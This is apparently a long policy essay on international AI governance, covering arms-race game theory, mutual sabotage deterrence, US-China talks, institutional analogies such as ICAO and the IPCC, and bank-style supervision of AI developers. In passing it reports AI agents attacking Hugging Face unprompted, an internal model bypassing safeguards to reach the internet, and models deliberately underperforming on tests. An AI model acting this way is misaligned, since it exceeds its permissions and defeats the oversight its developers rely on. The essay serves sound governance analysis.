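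The two games therefore call for different institutions, and which game applies depends on the estimated danger. If a catastrophe is worth 0 to the state that causes it, the expected value of the prize of 4 falls below 3 once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 25%. Two governments that estimate this chance differently could be playing different games over the same technology.

### Why safety work can add to the danger

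Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe built a fuller model in 2022. As Hatz summarises it, they combined the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race, in which states weigh power against the risk of catastrophe, with features of patent races, in which the winner gains an advantage but nobody knows in advance who it will be. In their model, investment in safety can raise total risk because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner. Competition is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

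An invented example, much simpler than the model itself, shows how the first result can arise. Suppose successful deployment is worth 10 to a state, an accident −20, and waiting 0. The state deploys only if the chance of an accident is below one third. At 50% it waits and imposes no risk on anyone. If researchers then cut the chance to 30%, deployment has an expected value of 1, so the state deploys and the world faces a new 30% risk of an accident. If further research cut the chance to 5%, most of that risk would disappear. In this example, the risk is highest when the system is just safe enough for the state to deploy it.

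With the same numbers, a close race is worse. Suppose six months of testing would cut the chance of an accident from 30% to 10%. A state with a year's lead can test and still finish first, which raises its expected payoff from 1 to 7. A state with a month's lead would lose the race while it tested and get nothing, so it deploys without testing and accepts the 30% risk.

This gives the race framing its best argument for export controls, since a longer lead leaves more time for testing. But the argument works only if the leader uses that time to test. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None had a clear answer, and American policy seems to imply that a larger lead is always better. A government that believes this will never consider its lead large enough to allow for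 caution.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If rival states can't agree to slow AI development, deterrence might still lead them to do so. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes MAIM as a regime in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical strikes on data centres.

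The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two arrangements have different requirements. Mutual assured destruction took shape in the early 1960s as the Soviet Union closed the nuclear gap with the United States. Each side had, or was building, forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither could expect to win a nuclear war.

| Condition | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
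|---|---|---|
| Visible red line | A nuclear attack, which radar and satellites can detect | A bid for AI dominance, much of it inside laboratories and data centres |
| Credible attack | Retaliation after a nuclear strike | Sabotage before the rival's project succeeds |
| What must survive | Enough weapons to strike back | The means of sabotage, while AI projects stay exposed |

The red line is the weakest of these. Unlike a missile launch, a bid for AI dominance happens by degrees, and a decisive part of it may consist of a company using a finished model for research. A rival that relies on spies and electricity bills might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison listed differences between AI and nuclear weapons that add to the problem: small laboratories and computing clusters can make advances, and the state of the art may change while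 diplomats are still negotiating. A defender of MAIM could reply that deterrence has never needed perfect information, because a government that merely suspects its rivals can see and disrupt its project has some reason to hold back.

MAIM's threat is more credible than a nuclear one, because corrupting a training run might kill nobody, while carrying out a nuclear threat could mean national suicide. But the saboteur would be attacking a nuclear power's infrastructure during a crisis, and would have to guess how that state would respond. Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipate part of this problem, and recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

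The last condition reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which became more stable when each side protected its weapons. MAIM requires each side to leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack, and any state that hardened, hid or dispersed them would weaken the deterrent. The superpowers faced a similar problem with missile defence, which could have made one side safe enough to strike first, and they limited it in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. An equivalent treaty for AI would have to limit the protection of data centres. Such limits are hard to reconcile with the stronger security that *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends to keep AI away from rogue actors. The two aims are compatible only if engineers can keep thieves out while leaving a rival state some way to do damage.

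Even if all the conditions held, the threat might only give states more time. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after they had become vulnerable to each other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would be. MAIM could make the powers vulnerable to each other, but they would still have to negotiate that shared understanding.

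### The case against the label

Most scholars in Hatz's review do not think that AI competition as a whole is an arms race. An arms race concerns weapons, and AI is a general-purpose technology that most people will never use as a weapon. If Chinese doctors get a better diagnostic model, American patients are no worse off and may eventually benefit. The same scholars accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI. The Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, announced in September 2026, is part of that narrower competition.

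The defence analyst Paul Scharre made a similar distinction in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that military spending on AI did not fit the usual meaning of an arms race, but that states still faced a security dilemma in which fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to deploy systems they had not tested properly.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, objects to the payoffs. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), she compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person's sprint could drown everybody. This resembles the second game above. It also weakens the argument that a state should race because its rival is racing, since a second runner makes the ice more likely to break. Whether she is right depends on the chance of catastrophe, and people who want to race disagree with her about that chance.

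Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, even before anyone was racing. Qian's account of Washington suggests how this might happen. Evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian attributes this to people mistaking ambitions for achievements and resources for usable capabilities, and treating single examples as representative. A later section covers experiments on whether race language changes people's choices.

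Calling AI an arms race between states also obscures competition between companies in the same country. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the US. If both are right, the closest race is among American companies, and a national government can enforce rules on its own companies in a way that nobody can on China.

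### Calls to slow down

The conduct of the leading companies in 2026 partly resembles a race. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this, because a company that is careful alone puts itself at a disadvantage and gives up its promise under pressure.

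By September Anthropic was asking everyone to slow down. Amodei cited the start of recursive self-improvement and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. His plan has three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The first is an assurance measure because it lets others see whether a company keeps its word. Anthropic adopted it without waiting for its rivals. The second needs government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

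OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. It later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve its successors. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that Amodei also asked Congress to impose a 60-to-90-day waiting period on every developer. OpenAI called for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

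So companies did slow down alone, even though this is against their interests in the first game. However, the delays were short, and both companies asked for rules that would bind their competitors, which is the remedy in that game. Amodei also backed three bills to tighten exports of advanced technology to China. He had written in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

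The dispute is over how much that allows. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

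ChinaTalk suggests that the United States may lose less of its lead by slowing down alone than either man assumes. Chinese developers learn from American models and copy methods that American companies have proved, and ChinaTalk estimates that without this they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of material to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would use up some of the lead, but probably not all of it. In the stag hunt, the payoff for being careful alone would be closer to 1.8 than to 1. The estimate is uncertain because nobody has seen Chinese developers work for long without an American leader to follow.

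### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. The comparison is apt in one respect. A hotline can stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it doesn't limit what either side builds. If a runaway AI agent broke into a Chinese power company from an American data centre, a quick call might keep China from treating the break-in as deliberate.

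Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new chip restrictions followed six days later. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the talks, China promised more cooperation on AI, though neither side announced a breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI.

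No written statement from the talks included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments had agreed in September to hold another exchange in November, but news reports up to early December mention no separate round of the dialogue and no use of the channel.

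In terms of the stag hunt, this offers little assurance, because it gives each side someone to call but very little evidence about whether the other is being careful. Sharing test methods would provide more evidence but is harder. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that complex safety technologies require close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

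Chinese experts have shown more interest in safety cooperation than in slowing AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong soon after the American essays of 30 November, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development came first and that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, favoured safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. These are the views of advisers, not of the government, but they suggest that an agreement on reporting and testing is a more likely next step than one on speed.

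## Other international bodies used as models: aviation, climate science, physics and finance

An agreement on testing and incident reports would need a body to write common rules and check whether states follow them. The IAEA does this for nuclear material. International bodies in aviation, finance and science do parts of the same job, mostly with less intrusive powers.

### Aviation: audits of states

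The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards for air travel. National regulators, not ICAO, license airlines and pilots. ICAO audits those regulators and publishes how well each state complies. Other governments can penalize states that fail. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the US. China and the European Union have related policies.

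This works because airlines want to fly abroad, and officials can refuse to let their planes land. The great powers also want much the same thing from aviation rules.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, adapt the arrangement to AI under the name "jurisdictional certification". An International AI Organization would certify states rather than firms. Certified states would license frontier models above a compute threshold (for example 10^24 FLOP, with later adjustments), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets than under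 a body modelled on the IAEA. A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms for it.

Boycotts tend to suffer from free-riding. Suppose countries A, B and C agree to shun AI products from D, which has no safety rules. B may keep buying from D while A and C bear the cost of the boycott. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. If B kept buying from D, it would then lose its own certificate and could no longer sell to A and C. However, a large market could break the scheme by leaving, because the remaining members would have less to lose by leaving too.

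The main mismatch with aviation is that AI, unlike a plane, doesn't have to physically enter a country to be used there. A customer can use a foreign model over the internet or download a copy, and a manufacturer can design a product with an uncertified model that leaves no trace in the product. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to change to cover software. Their scheme would put the most pressure on large companies that sell openly in many countries. Like controls on chips, it would do little about a leaked model.

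ICAO's auditors also have an agreed standard to audit against, which AI regulators mostly lack, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, but they differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself combined with a numerical trigger. An auditor could therefore confirm that two countries both regulate "general-purpose AI" without establishing that they regulate the same models.

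Standards may also go out of date before states agree on them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four, so far more developers could afford to build it.

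### Finance: blacklists, customer checks and a stability board

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, has influence without a treaty. Teams of experts from other countries and international bodies carry out "mutual evaluations" of each country. They check whether it has adopted the required laws and use 11 outcomes to judge whether those laws work. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks warier of doing business there. Ho and colleagues note that many states that aren't full members adopt FATF standards because they believe doing so is in their own interest.

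The second half of the evaluation is the part most worth copying, because a government could pass a strict licensing law for AI and never inspect anyone. An audit that covered only its laws would still give it the top score. Trager and colleagues therefore want certification to depend on results as well as laws.

But mutual evaluations are slow. The FATF plans to spend about six years on its current round. That is tolerable for banking laws, which change gradually, whereas a country's AI oversight could be adequate when the evaluators visit and useless two years later, with its certificate still valid.

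FATF standards also include know-your-customer rules, which require banks to verify who their clients are, keep records and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government impose similar duties on companies that rent out computing power. Providers would identify customers who buy more than a threshold amount, which the government would revise over time, and report those that pose a high risk. Officials would get early warning of a large training project by an unfamiliar buyer. Control over rented compute is also more precise than a ban on chip sales, because a provider can limit the quantity or cut off access at any time, whereas a seller can't easily recall a chip. The restrictions that the US imposed in November 2026 on chips that Chinese firms rent abroad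 depend on checks of this kind to identify who is renting.

Customers can evade know-your-customer rules for compute providers by splitting their purchases, as money launderers split large deposits. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a developer could buy a quarter of that from each of four providers. This is harder than splitting a deposit, because the separate sites would need fast connections to train one model, and regulators who received reports from all four might notice. A more serious mismatch is that banks report on their customers, while a frontier developer that owns its data centres is its own compute provider. Requiring providers to identify their customers would therefore give the government no new information about the company with the most capable models. Regulators can use know-your-customer rules to find unknown developers, but they would have to require known developers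 to report on themselves.

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis, to watch for threats to the financial system as a whole and coordinate the response. Its decisions have no legal force, but its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which can carry them out at home. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, used the FSB as the model for a "geotechnology stability board" in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). With support from national regulators, the board would try to prevent AI from destabilising international politics and coordinate the response to crises. They called the general approach "technoprudential", after the macroprudential policy that central banks use to protect the financial system.

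The FSB's members shared a fear that bank failures would spread across borders. When a large bank fails, foreign banks that have lent to it lose money, so each government has a reason to help contain the damage. Some AI accidents would also spread across borders, such as a runaway agent that moved through networks everywhere. But if an accident shut down one country's leading developer, its rival might gain from the delay. A stability board for AI would probably get honest information about accidents that threatened all its members, but much less about anything that revealed a member's weakness.

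### Climate science: a common account of the evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brings together scientists from many countries to assess published research and report what it shows, how certain it is and what might be done. It makes no rules. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent assessment, which drew on 14,000 papers. Governments review key documents line by line, but any change they request must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. A government will find it difficult to dismiss the findings later, because its own delegates approved the wording.

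An AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would address the objection that states won't act together until they agree on the threat. Ho and colleagues call it a Commission on Frontier AI and would have it follow the IPCC's rule of being relevant to policy without prescribing it.

The IPCC could summarise a mature science, but the study of AI risk is not yet mature. Climate researchers could check one another's work using public records of temperature and ice, while much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. Political interests can influence a panel's conclusions more easily when there is no established discipline, particularly if governments nominate the experts. Wide membership makes a panel more legitimate, but Ho and colleagues warn that it may also make meaningful consensus harder to reach. They suggest that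 smaller, less formal panels might cope better with the pace of change.

### Physics: a shared laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, opened in 1954 because no single European country could easily afford the machines its physicists needed. States share the cost, and scientists from many countries use the equipment. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the results to be published.

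People use "a CERN for AI" to mean at least two things. One is a joint project to build frontier models. The other, which Ho and colleagues call the AI Safety Project, would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to existing models so they could work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Safety research suits the CERN model better, since everyone benefits from it and companies may therefore spend too little on it. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) reports that the UN's advisory body on AI favoured a looser version, "a 'distributed-CERN' for AI" spread across countries.

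CERN never had commercial rivals, so physicists lost little by publishing and CERN didn't have to match company stock options to hire them. An AI laboratory would compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies and would need those companies to hand over models that are their most valuable property. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments for company researchers, and access that varies with the work. Researchers can often test a model for dangerous abilities through the interface that customers use. Studying its internal workings requires the weights, but an older model may be good enough. These arrangements make a safety laboratory plausible, but they don't help much with a public project to build the world's best model, which would also have to outspend the companies.

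### Why proposals combine functions

Each of these bodies does one or two things well, but an AI regime would need to do several at once. An assessment panel can show that a danger exists but can't make anybody respond to it. A certification body needs an assessment of the danger before it can write a standard, and it needs research before it can test for compliance.

These tasks are hard to combine in one large agency because they need different members. A scientific panel gains credibility by including countries with no frontier developers. A laboratory that holds powerful models has to restrict access, and Ho and colleagues say it may have to exclude states likely to use shared models for non-peaceful ends. A small group of leading states might have to set urgent standards first, although such a group can find it harder to recruit other countries later.

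Ho and colleagues therefore sort the functions into four institutions, some of which could overlap. The scientific commission and the safety laboratory could merge, because one would summarise research that the other was doing. Another institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be modelled partly on the vaccine alliance Gavi and provide access to advanced AI. States might accept safety standards in return for that access, so the standard-setting body could offer an incentive to comply as well as close markets to states that refused. Bremmer and Suleyman also combined models, proposing a scientific panel like the IPCC and arms control between the US and China in addition to their stability board.

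Some scholars in Hatz's review expect a "regime complex", in which several institutions overlap and none is in charge. Such an arrangement can start without a grand treaty, but it lets a state choose the body whose rules suit it best, which certification is supposed to prevent.

### What governments had built by late 2026

By late 2026 governments had created several new international arrangements for AI.

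| Body | Origin | Main task | Model its founders invoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | Forty experts assess the evidence every year | UN advisers cited the IPCC among several precedents |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Same UN resolution | Governments and others discuss policy | None in the resolution |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | China and 28 other states, July 2026 | Cooperation, access and common technical standards | None in the official accounts of its launch |
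| Pax Silica | The US and partner countries, December 2025 | Secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power | The G7 |

The UN panel follows an older body, the IPCC, more closely than other AI bodies follow their models, though its designers changed the parts that fit AI worst. The UN's advisers had warned in 2024 against replicating any precedent directly. Like the IPCC, the panel is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It reports every year and presents its findings to the Global Dialogue, and its members serve in a personal capacity. This should make it faster and less exposed to government editing. The drawback is that no government has to endorse its conclusions, and in February 2026 the US, whose companies hold much of the evidence, voted against appointing its members.

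In practice, WAICO is closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative than to ICAO, although it looks at first like an early version of the latter. It offers countries help with AI and asks little of them in return. China proposed it in July 2025, according to CGTN (2026). Its main functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, which lists no audits or penalties among them. Xi Jinping described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and António Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 governance initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi also promised 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing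 body with 29 founding nations* (2026). WAICO is growing, with Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signing the agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Pax Silica has the leverage that WAICO lacks, since its members include countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry. Jacob Helberg, the American official who led its creation, said it would be to the age of AI what the G7 was to the industrial age. The G7 is a club of rich allies, and the comparison accurately reflects Pax Silica's purpose, which is to protect its members' supply chains rather than to make AI safe. Countries can join without licensing or testing frontier models.

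Jurisdictional certification needs a common safety standard and markets that close to anyone who ignores it. ICAO's standards have force because the US, China and the EU all use them to decide whose planes may land. In AI, China has gathered states around a common safety standard and the US has gathered states around restricting market access, but neither group makes access to chips or customers depend on safety.

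## AI developers as banks: systemic risk and supervision

Even if countries certified one another's AI rules, each government would still have to supervise its own developers. Bank regulators have detailed methods for supervising private firms whose failure could hurt everyone else. These rules and supervision, called prudential regulation, aim to keep both financial firms and the financial system able to absorb losses. Governments rewrote much of this regulation after the 2008 financial crisis.

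A bank makes most of its loans with other people's money. Its shareholders keep the profit if the loans do well, but if the loans do very badly, they lose only what they put in, and depositors, other banks or taxpayers bear the rest of the losses. Shareholders therefore have a reason to accept risks that the public would refuse. The owners of an AI developer are in a similar position. They gain from releasing a model early, but if it helps someone shut down a power grid, they can't lose more than the company is worth.

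Banks also pose systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads or that many firms fail together from a shared cause. Both happened in 2008. Banks had lent to one another, and many held securities backed by the same American mortgages, so each could look safe while a fall in house prices threatened them all. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes a similar pattern among AI developers, which share training data, cloud providers, software tools and model designs. A jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, might work on several companies' systems before any of them had finished its review. A later section examines how often AI failures coincide. A single failure could also spread widely. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use. An attack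 on it could disrupt much of the economy even if the model itself had no catastrophic abilities.

Before 2008, supervisors couldn't see much of the danger in the financial system. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, the legal scholar Philipp Paech recalls that "shadow banks" worth some $60 trillion performed banking functions almost entirely out of regulators' sight. When their short-term funding froze, the losses spread to money-market funds. AI regulators may see even less, because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

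### Capital for a bank and for an AI developer

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, who absorb losses before depositors do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, ties the minimum to the riskiness of what the bank owns:

required capital = assets × risk weight × minimum ratio

A bank with 1,000 of assets at a risk weight of 50% has 500 of risk-weighted assets, so a minimum capital ratio of 8% requires 40 of capital. It can borrow the other 960. If it loses 30 on its loans, the owners bear the whole loss and have 10 left. If it loses 60, the owners lose their 40 and the lenders lose 20. At a risk weight of 100%, the same assets would require 80 of capital.

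AI developers have no loans to risk-weight, so the nearest equivalent is to multiply the size of a possible loss by its yearly probability. If an accident would cost $1 trillion, the expected annual loss is $100 million at a yearly probability of 0.01% and $10 billion at 1%. Nobody can yet say which probability is closer to the truth, and this hundredfold uncertainty is larger than most disagreements among bank supervisors about risk weights.

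Neither sum would pay for the accident, since $10 billion is only 1% of the damage. Banks cover their average losses with the interest they charge, and their capital is supposed to cover unusually bad years. On that principle, the developer would have to hold capital close to the full $1 trillion.

A smaller requirement could still change the developer's behaviour. Suppose capital costs the developer 5% a year more than borrowing. A requirement of $10 billion would then cost it $500 million a year. A safety measure that halved the probability of an accident would halve the requirement and save $250 million a year, which is a good reason to pay for the measure. If the requirement were $100 million, the same measure would save $2.5 million a year, which a frontier developer might not notice. The strength of the incentive therefore depends, like the size of the reserve, on the unknown probability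 of an accident.

### The other tools

In a stress test, supervisors describe a severe scenario, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, and estimate whether each bank would have enough capital left. AI developers do something similar when they test a model for dangerous abilities or red-team it (try to make it misbehave). But these tests usually cover one company's models at a time, whereas bank supervisors apply the same scenario to all the large banks and learn which losses would coincide. Mehta proposes adding exercises across the industry, including one in which several developers' models suddenly become more capable. Some AI models can also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, a problem that bank supervisors don't have.

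Large American banks have resident examiners, government staff who work on site throughout the year, read internal documents and question managers. Amodei wants to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would make them the closest counterpart in AI. But they would be there by invitation, which the company could withdraw, whereas a bank examiner can demand records and order changes. Mehta also wants regulators to employ their own machine-learning experts to check developers' claims. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already employ some such experts.

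Regulators designate certain banks as systemically important and require them to hold more capital. Mehta proposes a similar tier for AI developers that have exceptional capabilities or computing power, or that many other organisations depend on. Mendonca and Baily, writing on interest.co.nz, would replace the extra capital with proof of resilience, such as backup systems and a realistic way for customers to switch suppliers. Size alone is a poor basis for designation. As INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* points out, Silicon Valley Bank was below the threshold for the Federal Reserve's strictest scrutiny when it collapsed in 2023. Designation can also create moral hazard if investors conclude that the government would never let a designated developer fail.

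A resolution plan, or "living will", explains how the authorities could wind up or sell a failing bank while its essential services keep running. An AI developer would need plans for two emergencies. If it went bankrupt, someone would have to maintain the services customers relied on and keep the model weights secure. New Consensus proposes converting failed AI and computing providers into public utilities, funded by levies on the industry. If a model proved dangerous, the developer would have to shut it down, perhaps while other systems still depended on it. Mehta's version of the living will covers this second case, and writing one would help the developer find those dependencies in advance.

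Paech contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank, for which the authorities had procedures ready. Even then, they had to make an emergency exception to protect deposits above the insured limit.

The last tool, the countercyclical buffer, makes banks build up extra capital during a credit boom and lets them use it in a downturn. Under Basel III, the standards that followed the crisis, the buffer is normally at most 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, or 12.5 for the bank in the example. Supervisors consult a measure of how fast credit has grown relative to the economy, then use their judgement. Mehta proposes tightening safety requirements when frontier capabilities advance quickly and relaxing them when progress slows, guided by a "Capability Surge Index".

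The comparison supports tightening rules better than it supports relaxing them. A bank draws on its buffer to keep lending in a recession, but a lull in AI progress is not an emergency, and the dangerous abilities that models gained during the surge remain. Mehta's argument for relaxing the rules is partly political, since rules are more likely to survive a change of government if regulators loosen them when they can.

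### Mehta's two layers

Mehta's full proposal (July 2026) combines several of these tools in two layers. It covers the models that developers use internally for research, testing and production, because these are often the most capable and least regulated.

Layer A is meant to ensure that someone acts once a danger comes to light. Company staff, hired testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would report to a government clearinghouse. Their reports would cover dangerous abilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches, and alignment failures such as a hidden backdoor or a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The clearinghouse would pass each report to specialists in cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. These groups would have agreed on their first steps in advance, such as cutting a model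 off from a network. The clearinghouse could also notice when the same kind of jailbreak worked at two companies, even if neither company knew about the other's case.

In Mehta's American version, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports and CAISI would assess them. Neither agency can currently require developers to report such incidents, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

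Layer B sets the controls on each model. Its main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, plays the part of a bank's risk-weighted assets:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Scores for autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent testing the model, giving less weight to testers who lack independence or full access. An Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

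Mehta applies these to a hypothetical model that about 400 researchers use inside a company. It took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do with its tools, so the regulator uses the top of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10^25.

| Measure | Invented model | Illustrative threshold | Result |
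|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | 6.4 × 10^25 weighted FLOP | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25 | Strictest tier |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | 588 weighted hours, from 1,680 actual hours | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| Alignment Robustness Score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Too unreliable |

The company would have to stop the model from writing to software that feeds into its products, at least until an independent audit. It also couldn't give the model more users or tools, and it would have to accept an independent evaluation.

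The formulas reward openness, so fuller disclosure might have kept this model out of the strictest tier. The company is also 412 weighted hours short on testing. Its own staff would need about 1,370 hours to make up the shortfall, while a fully independent team with full access would need only 412.

Mehta calls these requirements buffers, but they differ from bank capital because the company gives up speed and freedom, as it would under a safety standard, instead of setting money aside. Regulators therefore don't need to estimate the cost of a catastrophe, but they must score autonomy and reach, which is harder than checking a bank's books. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can tell when the figures don't add up. Mehta acknowledges that AI capability has no such accounting rule, and that ratios and tiers could give false assurance. Pilot exercises would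 have to show whether the measures predict anything useful.

### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Effective Compute-at-Risk also depends on training compute, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an increasingly poor guide to danger. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Training it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Models of this type also perform better when they have more computing time to answer a question, which training compute doesn't include. It is also unclear whether training compute should include failed runs or the compute that a developer used to generate training data.

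They propose regulating large developers as firms. A law might cover any company that spent more than $1 billion a year on general AI research and development. The company could have to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, so nobody would need to decide when an updated model counts as new. Regulators could also deal with risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

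Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal sounds like bank supervision, but it uses finance mainly as a precedent. American law approves drugs one at a time, but it regulates many financial firms and insurers at the level of the company, partly because their products change quickly. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer's later actions seldom make it riskier, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A frontier developer is more like the bank in this respect, because it keeps running and changing its systems after customers start to use them.

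Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare the systemic risks of widely used AI to those of large financial institutions, and cite banking law on evasion. If a developer split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, regulators could treat companies under common control as one, as they do with banks. But Ball and Ramakrishnan don't recommend capital requirements or resolution plans, and the strictest regime they mention, without endorsing it, is the one for nuclear power plants. Little of their case against compute thresholds depends on the comparison with banks.

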